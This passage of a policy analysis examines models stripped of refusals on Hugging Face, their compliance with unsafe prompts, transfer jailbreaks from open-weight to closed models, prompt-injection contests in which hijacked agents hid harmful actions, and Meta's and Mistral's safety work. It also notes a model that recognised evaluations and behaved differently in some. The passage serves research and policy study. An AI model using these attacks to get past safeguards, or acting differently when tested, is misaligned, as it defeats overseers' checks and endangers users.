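The last two counts use narrower definitions, so the lower numbers in 2026 don't show that stripped models are becoming rarer. Garcia and colleagues found that the number of newly stripped models published rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before November 2025 to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that. The increase followed the release of a program that removes refusals with a single command. That program produced more than half of the new stripped models in early 2026.

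Stripped models are a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj's 8,608 were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026, and 6,500 stripped models would be about 0.2% of that total. Stripped models must be a larger share of derivatives, since both totals include original models, but none of these studies counted all derivatives.

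Most stripped models are also small. About 41% of those in the 10a Labs study had between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card, unlike GLM-5.3. Of all the stripped models in the study, 57% were made from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. The most common families were Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Garcia and colleagues think people choose Qwen because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese.

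### Who makes them and who downloads them

At least 1,055 accounts had published a stripped model by March 2026, and 61% of them had published only one. A much smaller group makes the compressed copies that people can run at home, and three accounts posted 52% of these. Sokhansanj judged from the account names that most of the people involved were individuals or small teams.

Downloads are just as concentrated. The 8,608 models in Sokhansanj's study had about 43.1 million downloads, and five of the 1,303 accounts received 60.6% of them. For comparison, one ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, had 38.4 million. These are counts of downloads, not people, and the site had no count for about a tenth of the stripped models.

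Lin and colleagues reported an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. That total includes Mistral's own releases, three of which had 42.5 million downloads between them, almost as many as all the models in Sokhansanj's collection. Mistral had released the most popular of the three without any moderation mechanism, so researchers studying missing safeguards need to distinguish those that outsiders removed from those the developer never supplied.

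### How often they comply

Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five originals. The modified models complied with 80.0% of them on average and the originals with 19.2%. Garcia and colleagues report that the figure for modified models was 74.1% in an earlier version of the study. Using different prompts, Lin and colleagues measured compliance rates of 69% for 84 models without safeguards and 23% for 22 models with them. For malware requests, the rates were 89% and 30%.

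Both studies found a large difference between the original and modified models in how often they complied with unsafe requests, though the rates depend on what counts as unsafe. More than a quarter of Sokhansanj's prompts concerned Chinese rules, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people outside China would want a model to write that poem. The difference was clearer for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people. The original models complied with almost none of those requests, while the modified models complied with more than 75%.

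A model can comply with a request and still answer it incorrectly. A small model, for example, may agree to explain how to make a weapon but get the chemistry wrong.

### From availability to harm

Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended stripped models. They classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Nine were dedicated malware generators. The largest group, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots.

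The 25% is a rough estimate, because an AI model did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy. Some of the posted code may also never have been used. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or an average of about seven each.

Lin and colleagues came closer to observing use by examining 188 AI applications available on the web. They found that 52 ran on models without safeguards. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. Much of the harmful material was sexual role-play, some of it involving children. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to such models, including instructions for building cheap alternatives to commercial hacking chatbots.

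There is little public evidence connecting a stripped model to a particular attack. NPR described the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert said on October 6, 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because the model runs on private machines and malicious code doesn't usually show which model wrote it.

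Some criminals have also used closed models. *Malla* (2024), an early study of malicious AI services, found these services using four models that lacked effective safeguards. Two were open-weight, and two were older OpenAI models available only through the company's service. The OpenAI models were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails.

The harm is best documented for image generators, which none of the three academic studies set out to count. The synthetic images of child sexual abuse that Casper and colleagues describe are themselves the harm, so investigators don't have to trace a later crime back to a model. Sokhansanj left image generators out partly because they are usually much smaller than language models, so people modify them and run them at home far more often. In June 2026, Stokel-Walker's colleague Shakeel Hashim reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for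 making fake nude images of senior US political figures.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reported. It is unclear when a model with its refusals removed breaks that rule, since the person who removed them may have had no particular use in mind.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The same account kept other models stripped of safeguards online, including another GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting conditions and that its maker says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity," which its makers say produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face didn't answer when Transformer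 asked why it had removed only the first model. If it did so because of the name, a maker could keep much the same weights online under a blander one.

The site mostly acts when users report a model, according to Lin and colleagues. About 16.5% of the models they identified remained available with a warning that they weren't suitable for all audiences.

Garcia and colleagues argue that removing an original stripped model does little, because each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies under other accounts. Acting against the few accounts that make most of the copies could have a larger effect. One of the three largest has disappeared from Hugging Face since the study collected its data, but the study didn't measure whether its models became harder to find. Removing a whole account can also take down harmless work. Another of the three has published more than 26,000 models, and only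 a small share of them are stripped.

Copies of a model can remain available even when the decision to remove it is easy. Düzgün found five models on Hugging Face that contained hidden malware or instructions meant to hijack AI agents. At least four were advertised as having no safeguards, so the likely victims were people looking for such models. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, two days after Düzgün published the findings. But one of the files was still available from Ollama, a separate service, where it had 173 downloads, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

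### The case for stripped models

Security testers need to write attacks, so a model that refuses to help is of little use to them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can also help catch criminals. A counterterrorism researcher suggested that police could use such models to simulate possible attacks. Safety researchers such as the FAR.AI team also need copies with the guardrails removed.

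Refusals also block legitimate requests, as Hugging Face found after its July break-in. An unmodified copy of GLM-5.2 was enough in that case, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need models with their refusals removed.

Other users object to companies setting the rules at all and want to set their own, whether or not they have a professional reason. The developer of one popular program for removing refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also argued that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent.

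He has also said that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). That may be true, but no one has the usage data to check it. Only 16% of the applications in the 10a Labs study were cybersecurity tools, and some of those were for attackers.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that stripped models help security professionals and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks handing out finished copies on a large scale is a different matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports this distinction, noting that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards.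 With a finished copy, they don't have to, though the distinction matters less as removal gets easier.

Andrew Arditi's research helped create the technique behind many of these models. In 2024, he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Transformer. According to 何's summary of his position, he would like researchers to look for a middle way that lets people customize a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

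### What "offset" would mean

Comparing the 6,500 stripped models with the number of safety papers doesn't show whether the models offset the community's safety work, because neither count measures effect. A developer might use one paper on filtering training data to improve every model it trains afterward, or might ignore it. One stripped model might have a million users or none. If Hugging Face deleted half of the compressed copies, the count would fall sharply, but most users could switch to the remaining copies.

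Some work, like FAR.AI's toolkit, would also count as both helping and weakening safety. Arditi's paper explained how refusals work, which helps people trying to strengthen them, and it gave others a method for removing them.

A better measure is the share of use that goes to copies with their safeguards intact. Suppose people send 100 million requests a month to a model and its derivatives. If 2 million go to stripped copies and 8 million go to copies that companies accidentally weakened while fine-tuning them, the share is 90%. If outsiders then publish a free tool that restores refusals for half of the accidentally weakened use, the share rises to 94%. The stripped copies lower the share by 2 percentage points and the tool raises it by 4. Because both effects are in percentage points, one can be subtracted from the other.

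Models stripped of their safeguards probably account for only a small share of ordinary use. Sokhansanj checked a large service that offers access to hosted models and found one uncensored model among 529. He also counted 43.1 million downloads of stripped models, while one version of Qwen alone had 38.4 million and three Mistral models had 42.5 million. Stripped models made up about a third of these downloads, so their share across the whole download site must have been far lower.

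If only 2% of use is on copies without safeguards, those copies give the developer little reason to cut its spending on everyday safety. In the earlier worked example, the share was 40%, and the developer wanted only 6 units of safety work instead of 10. At 2%, it wants 9.8 units. With 3 units of outside work, it pays for 6.8 itself, compared with 7 if nobody removed the safeguards.

Dangerous requests need to be measured separately because the people who make them have a reason to choose a stripped copy. Suppose people send 10,000 such requests a month and half go to stripped copies. At the compliance rates Sokhansanj measured, the stripped copies would answer 4,000 and the originals 960, compared with a total of 1,920 if everyone used the originals. Training the originals to refuse more cannot make up the difference, since the stripped copies would still answer 4,000 even if the originals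 refused everything. Safety work on the original model could offset the harm only if it made the model harder to strip or reduced its dangerous knowledge.

Measuring either share would require data on use. Companies that host models could report how many requests go to each version, and researchers could scan the internet for publicly accessible self-hosted servers and record which models they run. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered 320,102 publicly accessible services. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 machines running Ollama, of which about 1,500 answered a test question. Such scans miss computers that are properly secured or offline, and someone using a stripped model for a crime has good reason to use such a computer.

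## Attacks found on open-weight models that also work on closed ones

Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model can also use it to prepare an attack on a closed one. They can test as many prompts as they like without any company noticing, and they can use the weights to guide the search. An attack developed on one model that also works on another is called a transfer attack. The closed model's developer and anyone its users might harm bear the consequences, while the company that released the weights may lose nothing. Closed developers can also benefit from research on other companies' weights.

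### From 2023 to the newest measurements

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the basis for much of the later research. The researchers ran an automated search on the small open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco for text that would make them comply with harmful requests when added to the prompt. They then tested the text on five closed models, using 388 requests. Counting a request as a success if any version of the text worked, they found success rates of 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% for Claude 1, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without the added text, no model complied with more than 8% of the requests.

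Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna was also derived from Meta's Llama, so weights that originated at Meta had helped produce an attack on products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Zou and colleagues shared early results with all four companies before publishing.

The 2023 method has since become much less effective. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that a transfer version of it succeeded 31% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5, while a newer attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 19% against GPT-5. Two methods that use only prompts succeeded 41% and 43% of the time against GPT-4.1. An attacker without open weights could therefore have done nearly as well against GPT-4.1, so the transfer rate overstates how much harm the open weights added.

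The newest success rates come from *JailBound* (November 2026), in which Wu, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and tried them on other models. The average success rate was 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.5% for GPT-4.1 and 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models came out in 2025, and comparable rates for the latest closed models are hard to find.

Part of each success rate may not come from refining the attacks on Qwen. Against the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, the starting prompts succeeded 21.4% of the time before refinement, and the attacks refined on Qwen succeeded 41.2% of the time. Attributing the whole 41.2% to transfer would overstate the effect of the refinement by roughly a factor of two.

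Transfer was much rarer in the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). The 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, also hid it from the user. The organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of those that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL, 0% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

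| Study | Models used to develop the attacks | Success against closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | GPT-3.5 87%, PaLM 2 66%, Claude 1 48%, GPT-4 47%, Claude 2 2% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 1%, Claude Opus 4.5 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro 36%, GPT-4.1 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21% |

The two rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ partly because the studies set different tasks. Getting a model to write something harmful is easier than getting an agent to take a specific harmful action and conceal it.

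Attacks transferred far better in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition, found the same pattern with attacks on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack strong enough to beat a well-protected model exploits a more basic weakness that other models share. They also warn that participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

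If that pattern holds, a closed developer with strong safeguards learns little from attacks on weakly protected open models, while open-weight developers may learn more from attacks on Claude.

Some attacks hardly transfer between models. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get 14 models to make unauthorized payments. Excluding tests in which the model's own instructions told it to comply, 83 attacks worked on at least one model, but 43 worked on only one and none worked on more than five. A company could probably avoid a known attack of this kind by switching models, though it would gain no general protection.

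### Attacks that use images

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open-weight models that accept images as well as text, to see whether an image designed to defeat one model's safeguards would also defeat another's. Each image worked on the model it was designed for but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same language component. An image designed to defeat eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

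The exceptions were almost identical models. In one test, the models started from the same weights and differed only in some of their later training data. An image designed for one model raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the original target was about 87.5%. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open-weight models, but if an attack image rarely works on a second model whose weights are public, there is little reason to expect it to work on a closed model that the attacker knows less about. The researchers couldn't explain why images behaved differently from text, and they didn't claim that transferable image attacks are impossible.

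### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, and all of them are trained to predict what comes next, so they can end up organizing language in similar ways. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, with prompts the model treats as related close together. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse requests from certain regions of the map, but it can miss some spots. If two models have similar maps and similar refusal training, the training may miss the same spots in both, so a prompt that gets past one model may also get past the other.

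In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To compare two models' maps, they checked how often the models agreed about which of 10,000 harmless prompts were close to each other. They then ran each of 10,329 attack prompts ten times on every model.

An attack was more likely to transfer to a second model if it worked consistently on the first and if the two models had similar maps. Every highly similar pair shared more than a few weaknesses, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many. Similarity and shared weaknesses were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

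That correlation could have had another cause, such as similar safety training, so the researchers also made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. The largest increase in similarity score was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, attacks developed on the imitating model became more effective against the model it imitated. This supports the explanation Zou and colleagues gave for Vicuna and GPT-3.5. But all the models were open-weight, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect would be against a current closed service.

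Factors other than similarity also affect how well attacks transfer, presumably including the target's own resistance. Wu and colleagues' attacks from Qwen2.5-14B worked less often on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B (41.9%) than on Yi-6B, a model from another company (56.3%). Their results also complicate the finding about strong attacks, because of the two groups of attacks they produced, the one that was weaker against the source model transferred better to every target.

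The risk is more predictable when a company builds a closed product by fine-tuning an open-weight model. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the original model's internal calculations to predict whether an attack would carry over to a fine-tuned version. The predictions were right about 75% of the time or more for versions of one Llama 2 model. A company that keeps its fine-tuned weights private may still be exposed, because attackers can study the original public model.

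### What filters and monitoring prevent

An attacker who practices on an open-weight model usually learns to defeat the refusal behavior trained into its weights. They can't practice in private on the filters and monitoring around a closed model, unless the company uses a published filter such as Llama Guard.

Suppose a transferred attack gets past a closed model's refusals 30% of the time, and each of two filters misses 20% of harmful material. If the filters' errors are independent, the attack succeeds 1.2% of the time. If both filters miss the same material, it succeeds 6% of the time, so a second filter helps only if it catches material the first one misses.

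An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If each independent try has a 1.2% chance of working, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 70% chance of at least one success. If the company closes the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 11%. An attacker can open more accounts, but that takes time and may attract attention. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers with ten tries at giving models malicious instructions still succeeded about half the time.

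Zou and colleagues doubted that filters would help much. Claude's chat website appeared to screen prompts in 2023, but they got around this and noted that similar detectors had always failed in image recognition. Filters have done better since then. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks. They found none that worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 75% of the requests in any area, such as biological weapons or hacking. They credited this to more than a year of work on layered defenses at the companies with the most robust safeguards.

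The same tests found hundreds of such attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though both models are closed. Finding one by random search with FAR.AI's tools cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a particular target, including the 2023 method, so their results don't directly measure transfer from open weights. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) also supports a cautious reading. Most of the 28 attacks it studied on Claude models don't defeat the filters now in commercial use, but the strongest attackers can get past safeguards with little loss in answer quality.

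Transfer attacks matter most when a closed model can do something that open ones can't. Someone who needs only an open-weight model's abilities can remove its refusals and avoid the closed service.

### Safety methods that move to closed models

Bengio and colleagues write that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices developed on open-weight models. They don't give an example, and it is hard to document one from start to finish. For each of the two cases below, there is good evidence that a closed developer uses the method, but weaker evidence that the method began on open-weight models.

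Probes are small programs that read a model's internal calculations and flag signs of harmful use. Outside researchers mostly have to use open models to study probes, as they do for other interpretability research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added probes to Gemini, its closed model. But Google has Gemini's weights and could have developed the method without research on open models.

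The other is automated attack testing. Zou and colleagues needed model weights for their 2023 search for attacks, and they developed it on open models. Three of them (Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson) later worked on the agent competition at the security company Gray Swan AI. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, and Dziemian and colleagues, citing Anthropic, say that it is used to evaluate leading models. The people and the purpose connect Shade to the earlier research, although it may work quite differently.

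Simple defenses can also transfer between models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) studied 82 open and closed models from 24 providers. It tested protective text that a developer adds to a model's input, and found that text chosen for one model worked better on models that behaved similarly. Matching models by behavior reduced successful attacks by 4.1% more than matching them by company. Defenses chosen on three models were enough to cover the whole group. A closed developer could therefore test some protections cheaply on an open model, though the study doesn't show that any company has done so.

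As with data filters, a free method still takes work to apply. The Gemini paper thanks 15 people for helping add the probes to Google's service.

### Whose safety budget changes

Outside research on one company's open weights can change how much another company spends on safety. Suppose an open-weight developer and a closed developer each want 10 units of safety work. Outsiders study attacks on the open model, but its developer ignores the results and keeps spending 10. The closed developer learns that some of the attacks work on its own model, so it wants 14 units. The outside research saves it 1 unit of testing, so it spends 13. The two companies' combined spending rises from 20 to 23, but anyone who looked only at the open-weight developer's budget would conclude that the outside research had no effect.

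The same kind of research can also replace safety spending at a company that never released any weights. If outsiders publish a defense worth 2 units to a closed company and discover no new danger, the company spends 8 units on safety instead of 10.

The agent competition's organizers gave the participating labs the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, which saved the labs some searching but gave them more flaws to fix. The organizers also published 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model. The UK AI Security Institute and leading labs sponsored the event, which had a $40,000 prize pool, so the closed developers paid for some of this outside work.

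An open-weight developer has little financial reason to prevent attacks that harm only its competitors' services. It might even benefit if a competitor has to spend more on filters.

Checking for substitution would therefore also require data on closed developers' budgets from before and after a relevant finding. Product release dates aren't enough. Anthropic introduced its layered filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, almost two years after Zou and colleagues published their attack. The attack may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable by then, which gave the company another reason to protect them.

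## What developers have spent, staffed and said

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. Most of the evidence comes from job cuts, internal memos that reached journalists, and the documents companies release with their models. No open-weight developer is known to have cut its own safety work and given community oversight as a reason, which is the most serious accusation this evidence could support. Mistral came closest when it released an early model without safeguards and invited the community to help add them, but it was declining to start some safety work rather than cutting existing work.

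| Date | Event | Teams affected | Stated reason | Did the company cite outside scrutiny? | What replaced the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta disbands its Responsible Innovation team | About two dozen engineers, ethics experts and others | Unclear | Not in published accounts | Meta planned to reassign most of the staff |
| September 2023 | Mistral releases Mistral 7B Instruct without moderation | None known | The model was a quick demonstration | Yes, as hoped-for help with guardrails | Nothing at first, later Mistral's own tools |
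| November 2023 | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | The team that worked to prevent harm from Meta's AI | More resources for generative AI | Not in published accounts | Most staff moved to the generative AI group |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team | Researchers studying how to control AI smarter than people | Spreading the work across research teams | Not in published accounts | Other research teams |
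| Spring 2025 | Meta starts automating up to 90% of product risk reviews | Staff who reviewed privacy and social harms | Simpler decisions | Not in published accounts | Automated decisions, with audits |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs | Research, product and infrastructure staff | Faster decisions | Not in published accounts | Unclear |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts more than 100 risk and privacy jobs | Risk and privacy reviewers | Automation | Not in published accounts | Automated checks |

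### Meta's cuts

Meta's Responsible Innovation team, formed in 2018, helped other teams spot problems with their products. Fortune (2022) reported that when Meta disbanded the team, the company said it remained committed to the team's aims but did not guarantee every member a new job. Meta released its first Llama model five months later, so outside work on Llama can't explain this cut.

The breakup of Meta's Responsible AI team fits the accusation better, because it came four months after Meta published the weights of Llama 2. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) linked the breakup to a plan to put more resources into generative AI. Most of the team joined the group that built Meta's generative AI products. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, Meta representative Jon Carvill said the company would keep investing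 in safe AI and that the former members would support that work across Meta. Meta released its Llama Guard filter the following month, so it was still paying for some safeguards on open models, although staff must have started that project before the breakup.

Reassigning safety staff can preserve safety work or end it. Suppose all 20 members of a safety team move to a product group and spend half their time there on safety. The team is gone, but the equivalent of ten full-time safety staff remains. If they spend only a tenth of their time on safety, the equivalent of two remains. Carvill's statement doesn't show which is closer to what happened at Meta.

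In 2025 Meta began replacing human risk reviews with software. For years, reviewers had checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for harm to privacy, children or public debate. Under the new process, a product team fills out a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. The team then confirms it has met any requirements before launch. Meta said people would still handle novel and complex issues and that it would audit the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

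One former employee cited outside scrutiny as an argument against speeding up the reviews. This person told NPR that new Meta products attract so much scrutiny that outsiders regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. If so, outside scrutiny makes careless internal work riskier for Meta and gives the company a reason to want better reviews.

Meta made two separate cuts in one week that October. One eliminated about 600 jobs at Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Alexandr Wang, who leads the division, wrote to staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision." The cut affected the research lab FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, according to Nusca's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025). Meta spared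 TBD Lab, which works on its large language models and was still hiring. It is unclear how many of the 600 people worked on safety, and the cut may have had little effect on the safety of the next models.

Meta also cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told them that "we don't need as many roles" because of better automation, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* reported the same reason. Meta's own software had displaced these reviewers' work.

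Managers could rely on outsiders without admitting it, since the admission would look bad. Suppose outside work influenced all five of Meta's cuts, and each time there was a one-in-ten chance that the company would mention it. The probability that Meta would never mention it is then about 59%. Someone who had put the chance that Meta relied on outsiders at 50% should therefore lower it only to about 37%. Journalists quoted only parts of the memos, so Meta's silence is even weaker evidence against such reliance.

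The kind of work Meta cut is better evidence of whether it was relying on outsiders. It cut reviews of unreleased products, which volunteers with a copy of Llama could not have done because the reviews require access to internal plans. A company that wanted outsiders to take over some of its safety work would probably cut tasks they can do, such as searching for jailbreaks after release.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg warned that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and treated them as a reason for Meta to open-source less (Fortune, 2025). This also counts against the accusation, because it is hard to reconcile with a plan to leave safety to people who download the weights.

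### What Meta added in 2026

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as the company's first frontier model and its first without open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, is more than 150 pages long. Two teams wrote it, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and the other for AI security.

The teams judged that Muse Spark without safeguards would be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect and deter people who repeatedly tried to misuse it, and monitored users' long-term behavior for signs of a threat. Meta rated the remaining risk with these protections as moderate or lower.

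Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta had published much less about its tests of the open Llama models than about its tests of a later, closed model. This pattern might appear if the open-source community's safety work had crowded out Meta's own while its models were open.

There are other explanations, though. Muse Spark came from a new division, and Meta had just rewritten its rules for advanced models. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and adds loss of control. Meta may also have tested Llama more than it disclosed. The long report on Muse Spark shows that Meta tested that model extensively, but not that it spent less on earlier models.

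Outsiders helped test Muse Spark even though its weights were private, and their findings gave Meta's staff more work. The evaluator Apollo Research found that the model identified tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta followed up and found signs that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. An outside red team also found a handful of jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch.

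Meta also saved some effort by using a test developed outside the company. Its own scientists ran PropensityBench on Muse Spark, but the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* credits the test to researchers at the university and Scale AI. Scale AI isn't fully independent of Meta, because Wang was its chief executive before he joined Meta.

In June, Meta hired three founders and other staff from Virtue AI, a startup that made automated red-teaming tools and guardrails for businesses. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* quoted an internal post that called keeping AI systems safe "foundational" as Meta built more capable agents. The hires count as new inside investment, but they also took people away from a company that did safety work for others. Such moves raise inside staff without changing the total, so staff numbers can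 be a misleading measure of crowding out unless they account for people who changed employers.

### Muse Spark Open and the promised report

Meta resumed open releases in August 2026 with its Muse Glimmer model, and said it would publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. Muse Spark Open followed on October 15.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, which is the most direct evidence that the open-source community is not replacing the company's own safety investment. Outsiders can do safety training on a downloaded model, so Meta could have left the extra work to them. But Meta gave no figures in its announcement, so the training could have taken anywhere from a few days to several months.

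Meta put detailed test results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon." On December 5, 51 days after the release, the report was still hard to find, and it is unclear whether Meta had published it. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced Meta's new approach to safety, and the report on the original Muse Spark is dated 20 days later. Meta also published a report of more than 100 pages on the closed Muse Spark 1.1.

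A full report is especially important for the open model because some of Muse Spark's protections, such as monitoring, can't be released with the weights. Meta tested the complete deployed system, not the weights alone, when it measured the refusal rates it published for Muse Spark, which were 98.0% on one set of biology requests and 99.4% on requests about chemical agents.

Meta says Muse Spark Open met its framework's thresholds for release. The full report could explain how the model met them without monitoring, perhaps because it contains less information about weapons or because its refusals are harder to remove. The report could also show how dangerous the model is with its refusals removed, as OpenAI tested with gpt-oss before releasing it. Meta has said it applies the same standards to open and closed releases and evaluates models before and after adding safeguards, so it may already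 have some of these results.

Releasing a model before deciding whether to publish its weights can also limit crowding out. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights. If Meta really hadn't decided, it couldn't have planned its safety work around free help from people with the weights, as a developer that publishes weights on the first day can. It had to make the model safe enough for its own users first.

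### Mistral's invitation to the community

In its 2023 model card for Mistral 7B Instruct, Mistral described the model as "a quick demonstration" that people could easily fine-tune the company's base model. Mistral said that the model had no moderation mechanism and that the company looked forward to "engaging with the community" on ways to make the model respect guardrails, so that people could use it where they needed moderated outputs.

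By December 2023, Mistral had explained more fully in its documentation why it hadn't tuned its open models for safety. It said it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. Users who wanted a safer model could follow a guide to adding guardrails.

Mistral's release is the best evidence that a developer left safety work undone because it expected other people to do it. Mistral identified a missing safeguard, released the model anyway and named the people it hoped would help. But the company was only five months old, and a new company in a hurry might have skipped safety tuning even if it expected no help. The December explanation was also about giving customers a choice, which is different from asking volunteers to oversee the model.

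The community did provide some of the help Mistral had hoped for. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* describes a test that used adversarial prompts "kindly provided by the community." Mistral itself wrote a four-sentence instruction telling its models to avoid harmful content, and reported that they refused every prompt in the set when given it. However, anyone running the weights could leave the instruction out. Mistral has since deprecated it in favor of newer guardrails.

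In November 2024 Mistral AI released a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories and was trained particularly on 11 languages. Mistral used the same service to protect its own chatbot, Le Chat. The company's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) called such guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments" and noted growing enthusiasm for them among companies and researchers. This outside interest had apparently become one of Mistral's reasons to build its own service, about 13 months after it had asked the community for help.

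Mistral continued to invest in such tools and did not leave guardrails entirely to outsiders, even if it had once planned to. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes guardrails that use a newer moderation model and can block a request before it reaches the main model. Customers can change the threshold for each category or turn a category off. The company also built its own open filter, Shieldstral.

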